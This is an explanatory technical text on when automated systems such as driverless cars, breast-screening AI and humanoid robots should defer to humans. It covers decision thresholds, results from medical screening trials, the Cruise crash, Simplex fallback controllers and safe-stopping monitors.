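Passing and asking have the same expected loss when 1,000*p* = 0.2 + 20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2/980, or about 0.02%. Asking and staying stopped have the same expected loss when 0.2 + 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.8/21, or about 3.8%. The car should pass when *p* is below 0.02%, ask when it is between the two values, and stay stopped without asking when it is above 3.8%.

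Without a remote person to ask, the car would switch from passing to waiting at about 0.1%. With one, between 0.02% and 0.1% the car checks before passing, and between 0.1% and 3.8% it may get permission to pass instead of waiting.

Above the upper limit, the car should wait until the scene changes, because no answer from the person could justify moving. This limit is less intuitive, since a car that is 50% sure seems to need help more than one that is 99% sure. But if the chance of loading is 50% and the person misses one active signal in 50, a reply of "no signal" would only reduce that chance to about 2%, which is still twenty times the level at which the car should pass.

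In general, if *L* is the cost of wrongly passing, *w* the cost of a needless wait, *a* the cost of asking and *m* the person's miss rate, the two limits are

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{a}{L(1-m)}, \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{w-a}{w+Lm}.$$

The upper limit depends heavily on the person's miss rate. It rises to 13% if the miss rate is 0.5% and falls to 0.8% if the miss rate is 10%. The lower limit hardly changes. An operating organisation that doesn't know its staff's miss rate therefore can't work out when it is worth asking a person.

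### Simplifications in the example

The example assumes that the person never reports a signal that isn't there and misses the same share of signals in clear images as in murky ones. It also sets a fixed penalty for asking, although the penalty would rise if the person were busy. It assumes that waiting is safe, but a car that stops in a live lane may be hit from behind. The car in the example makes one decision and keeps to it, whereas a real car gets new images many times a second.

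Measuring a child's injury and a passenger's delay on one scale is a larger step, and some people would refuse to take it. For school buses, the law has largely settled the matter by requiring drivers to stop when the signals are on, but a legal rule can't remove uncertainty about whether they are on. The calculation applies to that uncertainty and doesn't override the duty to stop.

The lower limit, about one loading bus in 4,900, is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate among buses below the limit was no higher than this, a company would need to observe about 15,000 such buses and find none loading. Few companies will have that many for one kind of situation, so a sensible designer would set the limit lower than the formula gives, even though the system would then ask more questions.

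### Slowing down and looking again

The car has a further option, the combination of cautious driving and extra sensing that the National Academies recommend.

Suppose the chance of loading is 1%, where asking has an expected cost of 0.40. The car could instead creep forward to see the side of the bus, at a cost of 0.05 in delay. If the closer view reveals 99% of active signals and gives a false alarm for 1% of inactive ones, there are two possible results:

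- With no signal in view, the chance of loading falls to about 0.01%, and the car can pass.
- With a signal in view, the chance rises to 50%, and the car stays stopped.

This plan has an expected loss of about 0.16, including the delay. That is less than half the loss from asking the remote person, and the plan takes none of that person's time.

The calculation assumes that the second look will make different mistakes from the first. If the lens is dirty or the model has never seen this type of bus, the model may give the same wrong answer for ten more images. Moving to a new position or using another sensor is more likely to help than running the same model on the next frame.

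Robots can also act to get information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research, note that an image may show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain, and that a small push can reveal how the object responds to force. However, reaching for the object may block the camera's view of it. They also warn that reducing human interventions may lower cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. This could happen if a system kept taking another look to avoid asking a person for help.

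Caution can also make a mistake less harmful without making it less likely. A car that passes an unidentified object at walking pace has more time to stop. If slowing down reduced the harm of an error from 1,000 to 100, the highest chance of error at which the car may proceed alone would rise tenfold, to about 0.2%. Slowing down makes sense for a cardboard box at the roadside, but the car still has to stop for a school bus.

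### The risk–coverage curve

Designers often don't know the costs precisely enough to calculate a limit. They can instead plot how the error rate changes as the system takes on more cases. The horizontal axis shows coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone, and the vertical axis shows risk, the error rate among those cases. To draw the curve, they rank test cases from highest to lowest model confidence and recalculate the error rate as they add each case.

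The imaginary pedestrian detector from the previous section made 225 errors in 1,000 outputs. Ranking those outputs by confidence gives this curve:

| Coverage | Errors among cases decided alone | Risk | Error rate in the group just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 of 500 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 70% | 100 of 700 | 14.3% | 25% |
| 80% | 135 of 800 | 16.9% | 35% |
| 90% | 175 of 900 | 19.4% | 40% |
| 100% | 225 of 1,000 | 22.5% | 50% |

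The limit should be based on the last column. When coverage rises from 50% to 70%, 50 of the 200 extra outputs are wrong, or one in four, although the average risk rises by only about four percentage points. Chow's rule applies to each case separately, so the system should stop taking cases once the next one's chance of error reaches the cost of asking a person.

The curve depends only on how well the confidence values rank the cases, so a badly calibrated model can still have a good curve if its errors are concentrated among the cases with the lowest confidence. The curve also leaves out any mistakes the person makes on the deferred cases.

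### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends a person the cases the model is least sure of. To reduce mistakes, it is better to send the cases that the person is more likely than the model to get right. A model might be 70% sure of a police officer's hand signal that almost any adult would understand, and 60% sure of a shape in fog that nobody could identify. Chow's rule would send the shape in fog first, although the person can help only with the hand signal.

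Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*, a method that trains a model to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person it defers to. They showed that ordinary rejection is a special case in which every deferral carries the same penalty. Because real decision-makers are better at some cases than others, the model can learn to handle the cases the person does badly and defer the rest.

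Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a practical way to train such a model. They add one more output, "defer", to the list of possible answers. Each training example contains an input, the true answer *y* and the person's answer *m*. If $q_y$ is the share that softmax gives to the true answer and $q_{\text{defer}}$ the share it gives to deferral, training minimises

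$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for the right answer. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples where the person was right ($\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 for those examples and 0 otherwise). With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model gives "defer" the largest share exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

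Suppose the true probabilities are 60% for "pedestrian" and 40% for "cyclist", and the person gets such images right 90% of the time. The ideal shares for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "defer" are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, each divided by their total of 1.9, so "defer" has the largest share, at 47%. If the person were right only half the time, the total would be 1.5, and "pedestrian" would have the largest share, at 40%.

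The training data is hard to collect because it requires recording people's answers to a large set of cases whose true answers are also known. Both papers relied largely on simulated people in their experiments. The trained model also reflects the people who supplied the answers, so if a company replaces its remote staff or gives them better screens, the rule for deferring to them is out of date, even if road conditions are the same.

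The method as described also counts all errors equally. For the stopped bus, a developer would have to weight the training examples by how serious each error would be, or train the model to estimate both probabilities and put those estimates into the formulas above.

### Too few people, or people who find the same cases hard

If people can take only a limited number of cases, the system should send them the ones where an answer reduces expected loss the most. For the stopped bus, the reduction is the expected loss from the car's best choice without help minus the expected loss from the person's misses. It is about 0.98 when the chance of loading is 0.1%, 0.79 at 1% and 0.37 at 3%. At 50% it is negative, so a system that sent people its "most uncertain" cases, meaning those closest to 50%, would be asking about cases it should handle alone.

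The usual way to apply such a limit is to raise the penalty for asking until the staff can answer all the questions. If the penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the range in which the car should ask shrinks from both ends, to between 0.06% and 1.9%. If the penalty is above 0.98, the car should never ask. A staff shortage therefore increases both the number of cars that pass unaided and the number that sit waiting. A later section covers how many people a service needs.

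The second complication is that cases with uncertain model outputs are often hard for people too. Suppose the remote person misses 2% of active signals on average but 30% of those in dark, blurred images. For such images, the car should ask the person only when the estimated probability of an active signal is between 0.03% and 0.27%. Above 0.27%, it should stay stopped or find a better view.

This can also make the combination worse than the person alone. If people make errors on 2% of the 500 outputs where the pedestrian detector is most confident, and on 20% of the other 500, they would be wrong 11% of the time working alone. If the detector decides the first 500 itself, with its error rate of 10%, and people decide the rest, the combined error rate is 15%. That is well below the detector's own 22.5%, and people do half the work, but it is still higher than their 11%. A later section explains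 how to calculate the safety of such combinations properly.

### CoDoC

Medical screening has produced the best evidence on these rules, because it covers a very large number of cases and the true diagnosis usually becomes known. The closest medical equivalent of learning to defer is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model and needs no access to the images. It uses the model's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the true diagnoses from past cases to estimate at which scores the clinicians were more reliable than the model. For each new case, it then accepts the model's result or defers to the clinicians.

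On stored mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

This design sends the doubtful middle group to clinicians and uses the data to set that group's boundaries. However, the clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work. They might perform differently if they knew that software had removed the easy cases, or if nearly every image were difficult, and replaying old records can't test this.

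### PRAIM

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women don't have cancer. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when radiologists at 12 German sites could use software called Vara MG. The study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69.

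The software has separate models for two tasks. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tags the least suspicious examinations "normal". The other, tuned to raise few false alarms, selects the most suspicious ones for a "safety net". The developers set the limits to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and select 1.5% for the safety net. The remaining 39% or so are the doubtful cases, which the software leaves unlabelled and radiologists read as they would without it.

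The safety net alerts a radiologist only after the radiologist has judged the examination clear. This order is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Among the 260,739 women in the group with software support, the safety net selected 3,959 examinations, and radiologists saw an alert for 2,233 of them. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though a second reader working without the software might have caught some of them.

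After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. In an earlier test of the same approach on stored images, a radiologist and the software together detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for an average radiologist alone and 84.6% for the software alone, and gave fewer false alarms than either, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*.

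PRAIM's result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because nobody assigned the women to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and the "normal" tag was already visible in their worklist. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with the software and then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This put more of the cancers into the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan, and several checks supported their corrected result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial with the same numbers would be.

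Many of the extra cancers were early ones that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Some of the early cancers would never have caused harm, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the selection problem by assigning 105,934 women at random. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

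Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the results by score for the women in the program's group who were among the first 80,000 to enrol:

| Score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
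| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The uncertain middle group here is the examinations scored 8 or 9. One radiologist read them with the program's marks, which is less human attention than standard care provides, whereas PRAIM gave its middle group two readers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the program failed to score 368 examinations in the whole trial, 342 of them because of software failure. These examinations got ordinary double reading, so a missing score led to more human attention.

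In the full trial, radiologists found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it. False positives were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and the number of readings fell by 44.2%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists' judgment did much to keep false alarms down. The program flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

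The number of cancers found at screening is an incomplete measure, because screening can find more harmless cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with the program and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups.

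The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The program passed because the upper limit was just below the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The trial is good evidence that halving the readings did no great harm, but weaker evidence that it prevented interval cancers.

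MASAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which helped. Radiologists had fewer examinations to read, saw a score for how suspicious each one was, and saw marks on the images. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists look harder where cancer was more common. Better detection among the highest-scoring examinations could have hidden worse detection among those scored 8 or 9, which no longer had a second reader. One unit in Malmö did all the reading, with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so results may differ elsewhere.

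### Diagnosis without a reader

In PRAIM and MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination. By contrast, in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a device for diabetic eye disease, to give a result that no doctor checks. The device examines photographs of the retina that staff take in an ordinary clinic. It either reports more than mild disease and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another test in a year.

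Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. It detected 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whose reference images experts could grade. When the photographs are too poor, staff retake them, widening the pupils with drops if necessary. This is the same kind of hedge as the car's closer look at the bus. If the new photographs are also too poor, staff refer the patient.

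IDx-DR therefore defers when an image is too poor to read, but it still classes a borderline result from a clear image as positive or negative. About one in eight patients with the disease got a negative result, and no one would have a chance to notice the error until their next test a year later. That delay is more acceptable for a disease that usually progresses slowly than it would be for detecting an obstacle on a railway line.

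The Spanish AITIC trial applied similar automation to breast screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women whose examinations went through two procedures in parallel. One was standard double reading, and in the other the program cleared low-risk examinations without any human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its support.

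The automated procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the recall rate rose by a relative 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, and that the program cleared exams it scored from 1 to 7. Two radiologists read the uncertain exams, those scored 8 or 9, whereas MASAI, in Sweden, used one.

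In AITIC, radiologists following the standard procedure also read the 19,917 examinations that the program had cleared, and found 11 cancers, which are some of those that automation would have missed. Leaving those examinations unread would have saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of these cancers. At 50 readings an hour, a rate that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 72 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer. Whether saving that time justifies missing these cancers depends on what else the radiologists would do with it. Judged by the number of cancers found, it did in AITIC, where the automated procedure found 30 more overall.

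### Cancers in cases tagged normal

Three of these studies give figures for cancers among the examinations the software rated safest. The split between the two kinds of imaging in AITIC is an estimate based on the workload figures.

| Study and group | Examinations in the lowest-risk class | Cancers people found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, with software | 154,891 | 20 | 1.3 |
| PRAIM, without software | 107,164 | 25 | 2.3 |
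| MASAI, first 80,000 women | 30,464 | 6 | 2.0 |
| AITIC, ordinary mammography | about 10,800 | 2 | 1.9 |
| AITIC, tomosynthesis | about 9,100 | 9 | 9.8 |

The rates for ordinary mammograms are low and fairly similar across different countries and programs, which is encouraging. The rate for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, is about five times as high. The program may be worse at reading those images. Or the images may let radiologists see cancers that ordinary mammograms hide, in which case the rates for ordinary mammograms are low partly because the hidden cancers weren't counted.

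The two PRAIM rows also deserve some suspicion. Radiologists found proportionally fewer cancers in normal-tagged examinations when they used the software that showed the tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 on unlabelled ones. This pattern would appear if the tag made radiologists look less carefully. But the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference, and different radiologists contributed to each group, so the pattern is only a reason to investigate further.

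Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15.0% lower. But this estimate subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in that group. Women whose cancers were missed by both the software and the radiologists count as healthy until symptoms or a later test reveal the cancer. The study followed most women for well under two years, so it had no interval-cancer results. AITIC can't provide them either, because every woman had the benefit of both procedures.

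Other evidence suggests that the missing number is not negligible. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* examined Norwegian screening records with two versions of Transpara. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%. More than half of the interval cancers had scores that would have sent them to a single reader in MASAI, or possibly to none in AITIC.

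A much smaller American study, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool for mammography in patients with prior breast surgery or indwelling biopsy clips*, looked at 18 interval cancers. The tool had given 8 of the earlier examinations a low score and had marked the right place in only 3 of the 18. Mammograms of women with prior breast surgery or biopsy clips are harder to read than most, so the figures don't apply to general screening, but they suggest that a screening programme might exclude these women from automatic clearance.

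The limits may also need to change. PRAIM and MASAI set theirs to put a chosen share of examinations into each class, which keeps the workload predictable but lets the error rate vary with the patients and the machines. MASAI's top class was supposed to hold about 10% of examinations but held 7.2%. Researchers who ran Google's mammography system alongside normal work at 12 British sites had to recalibrate its threshold because the cases differed from the earlier data, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

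A programme that stops reading low-risk examinations also loses its most direct way of finding out whether the limit is still right. Rereading a random sample would be of limited help, because at two cancers per 10,000 cleared examinations, a radiologist would have to reread 5,000, on average, to find one. The programme would have to link its results to a cancer registry and wait about two years for the interval cancers to appear, while the software went on clearing patients under the old limit.

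## What the system does while it waits for help

A car that sends a remote person a question about an object in the road keeps moving while it waits. The answer may take several seconds, or never arrive if the connection fails. The car therefore needs to behave in a way that stays safe throughout the wait, even if no answer comes.

### The time condition

Asking before acting works only if the whole exchange fits into the time that the hazard leaves:

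$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{respond}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}} < t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

The left side adds up the time the system takes to detect that it is uncertain, the time needed to transmit the images and the answer, the time the person needs to connect, look and decide, and the time the resulting manoeuvre takes. If the total exceeds $t_{\text{hazard}}$, the system has to act before asking the person.

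A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects something it can't identify 100 metres ahead will reach it in 7.2 seconds if it doesn't slow down. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) uses a braking rate of 3.4 m/s² for a driver who brakes firmly but not as hard as the car allows. At that rate, the car needs 28 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.0 seconds without braking. The other times in the table are invented, and the next section gives measured network delays.

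| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detecting the object and registering doubt | 0.5 |
| Sending images and receiving the answer | 0.5 |
| Person connects, looks and answers | 8.0 |
| Braking to a stop, if the answer is "stop" | 2.0 |
| Total | 11.0 |
| Time until the car reaches the object | 7.2 |

The car should start slowing as soon as it requests help, because at constant speed it would hit the object before the answer arrived. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², down to 20 km/h, it can delay its final braking until 13.3 seconds after the object came into view. The answer takes 9.0 seconds, which leaves 4.3 seconds to spare.

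If nobody answers within 13.3 seconds, the car stops before it reaches the object. It can avoid a collision without the person's help but needs that help to continue. Aurora made the same claim about its trucks. A designer can test the claim by assuming that nobody ever answers and checking what the vehicle does.

The example is easy because the object stays still. If the object might be a person about to step into the lane, the car may have less than a second to react. No remote help is fast enough for that, so the car's own software has to respond.

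### Minimal risk conditions and safe states

A minimal risk condition is a stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The movement that gets it there, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping, is a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest available risk, or even an acceptable one. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk, and notes that a minimal risk condition may not meet this definition. A draft of ISO 21448 treated the two terms as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them.

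The distinction makes sense because a car stopped just past a blind bend is as stationary as one stopped in a quiet lay-by, but a driver coming round the bend may hit it. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that simply braking, without assessing the surroundings, doesn't deserve to be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle that does this may still reach a minimal risk condition, but only by luck.

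### Switching to a simpler controller

Something on board has to decide when to give up on the normal plan. A long-established design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha and which engineers have since applied to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety. In newer systems this is often a learned component.
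- A safe controller does much less, perhaps only braking in a straight line, and is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The design originally let engineers try out a new controller on a safety-critical system, or update one while the system was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machine learning because complete verification is still infeasible for realistic learned systems but may be feasible for a small controller and a switching rule.

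The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still recover. For a car approaching an obstacle at speed *v*, with a safe controller that can brake at rate *b* and a delay *τ* before the brakes act, the learned controller may stay in charge only while the distance *d* satisfies

$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s², the monitor has to switch at about 31 metres. If engineers can guarantee only 2 m/s², perhaps because the road may be wet, it has to switch at about 51 metres, even when the road is dry.

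Every such margin restricts the learned controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in general terms that the learned controller can use only the states from which engineers have certified that the safe controller recovers. They propose using several safe controllers and computing the certified region for current conditions while the robot is running. In their tests of a mobile robot following a path, the system stayed safe when they injected faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to avoid unnecessary switching by letting the learned and verified parts cooperate in perception, whereas earlier versions exchanged information only about control.

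Perception is also the design's weakest point. The switching rule above needs the distance to the obstacle, so a monitor that relies on the same detector as the learned controller will not switch for an obstacle the detector has missed. A verified safe controller doesn't help if it is never given control, or if it acts on wrong information about the vehicle's surroundings.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Cruise (2024) later published a law firm's report on its dealings with regulators. The law firm left the safety of the vehicles to engineers. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from that report and a partly redacted technical study. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

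| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h, then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip, caused by the trapped pedestrian, makes the software slow the taxi |
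| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

No remote person could have helped before the impact. Braking the moment she entered the lane would have prevented the collision, according to Koopman, but only onboard software could have reacted within 0.78 seconds.

After it stopped, the taxi had time to request human help. It was stationary on a street with a 25 mph limit, and waiting would mainly have blocked a lane. Instead it paused for about a twentieth of a second, then began a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition. This dragged the woman some 6 metres at up to 12 km/h and injured her further.

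The software had classified the crash as a side impact. According to the US Department of Justice, it did not detect that a pedestrian was underneath the car. But Koopman notes that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and that the software had braked for an obstacle it presumed might be a person. Because that obstacle vanished from its tracking at the moment of a collision, the "side impact" classification should have counted as very uncertain, whatever confidence the software assigned to it.

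*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have prevented the dragging. This conclusion is persuasive because the remote staff connected within seconds and had video and sound of the collision, but it depends on them understanding the scene and telling the car not to move.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the car might "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2023), further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

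San Francisco had repeatedly complained about robotaxis stranded in traffic, which gave Cruise a motive to make its cars clear the road quickly. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design, though the reports don't establish that it did. The complaints were reasonable, so a rule that cars always stay still would not be enough.

### When a stopped vehicle is the hazard

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public accounts of automated vehicles that caused problems by stopping. They drew on news reports, city documents and a hearing in the California legislature, and labeled each case by whether perception, planning or control had fallen short. Their table has 11 entries from 2022 to 2026, most with two labels. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five.

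A stopped car can put people at risk without hitting anything. About ten robotaxis once blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach by stopping at the same time. In Austin, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, but partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In March 2026, another car in Austin reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance.

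Tandon and colleagues conclude that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a collision but may still leave the vehicle in other people's way. They want vehicles to recognise police officers and firefighters, follow spoken or gestured instructions, and accept remote guidance. One gesture recogniser they cite was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested under controlled conditions, without smoke or bad weather.

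The collection is thin evidence. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and five of the entries come from a single hearing. Some entries aren't about stopping, including one in which a car drove away from police and one about a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues also attribute the harm in the Cruise crash to a sudden stop, although the timeline shows that the dragging began when the car moved again. The cases show that a stop can endanger others, but they don't show how often this happens.

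In a 2025 simulation, Brettin and colleagues tested what happens to the driver behind when a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of cars following each other on a straight city street. In each scene, the car in front braked immediately, and the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay. The ranges below come from using two models of that driver.

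| Reaction time of driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The longer reaction times are not extreme. One source cited by Brettin and colleagues gives 2 seconds for the great majority of drivers, and American road designers assume 2.5. Drivers can often anticipate having to brake when they see a red light or a child near the kerb, but a lost radio link gives no visible warning.

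These percentages are not crash rates, because many of the scenes are successive frames of the same two cars, and the simulation leaves out how often connections fail or how often somebody is following closely. The driver behind also never brakes harder than 3.4 m/s², though a frightened driver might. The comparison between the columns is still informative. Gentler braking prevents many of the rear-end collisions, but it doubles the stopping distance from 50 km/h, from 28 metres to 56. Only a car that can still detect what is in front of and behind it can choose between gentle and hard braking accordingly.

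### Robots that fall over when they stop

An emergency stop can cut the power to a fixed factory robot, but a walking humanoid would collapse if it lost power. The humanoid has to run a stopping routine that keeps its balance and brings it to a stable stance, and that routine doesn't work from every position.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the safe-stoppability of a state *x* as a probability:

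$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = P(\text{robot reaches the stable stance in time, without a fall or collision} \mid \text{stop begins in } x).$$

A state counts as stoppable if this probability is above a chosen threshold. The probability depends on the stopping routine as well as the robot, so a better routine makes more states stoppable.

The researchers studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it and puts it down. Testing thousands of emergency stops on the real robot would have wrecked it, so they recorded its states during the task, loaded them into a simulator and ran the stopping routine from there. They labelled each run safe or unsafe and trained a neural network to predict the label from the state. To limit the simulation needed, they sampled most densely where the network's earlier predictions had been wrong.

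| Test | Training examples | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted sampling | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot, targeted sampling | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

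Targeted sampling needed roughly 40% less data than even sampling to recognize unsafe states about as well. It raised more false alarms on the real robot, but that test used only five runs of the task.

In the training data, about 35% of the states sampled evenly from the real robot's runs were unsafe. If somebody had pressed the emergency button in one of those states, the simulated robot would have fallen or hit something. Most of the danger came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, because its arms were close to other things and the stopping routine did not take its surroundings into account.

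Sun and colleagues propose that the monitor should also trigger a stop by itself, before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop. This is the Simplex rule applied to walking. But if picking up an object usually takes the robot into such states, the monitor would keep interrupting the job, and a stopping routine that avoids nearby objects would be a better remedy. Sun and colleagues also suggest using the failures the monitor finds to improve the routine.

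They also argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability level in industrial safety standards, because with a strict enough threshold it recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation. With that threshold, it also misclassified 38% of safe states. On the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states. When simulated ground friction was higher than usual, it recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, because the robot's feet gripped where they would normally slip a little, and the robot tipped over. A factory that changed its flooring would have to test the monitor again.

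### Fallback ladders

A system usually has more than one fallback, and designers can arrange them in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set out a ladder for a robot that has no acceptable action left:

1. **Stop**, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. **Recover**, by backing up to the last state in which the robot had an acceptable action.
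3. **Replan**, by generating more possible actions over a shorter period.
4. **Call a person** to operate the robot remotely, and save the sensor data for later analysis.

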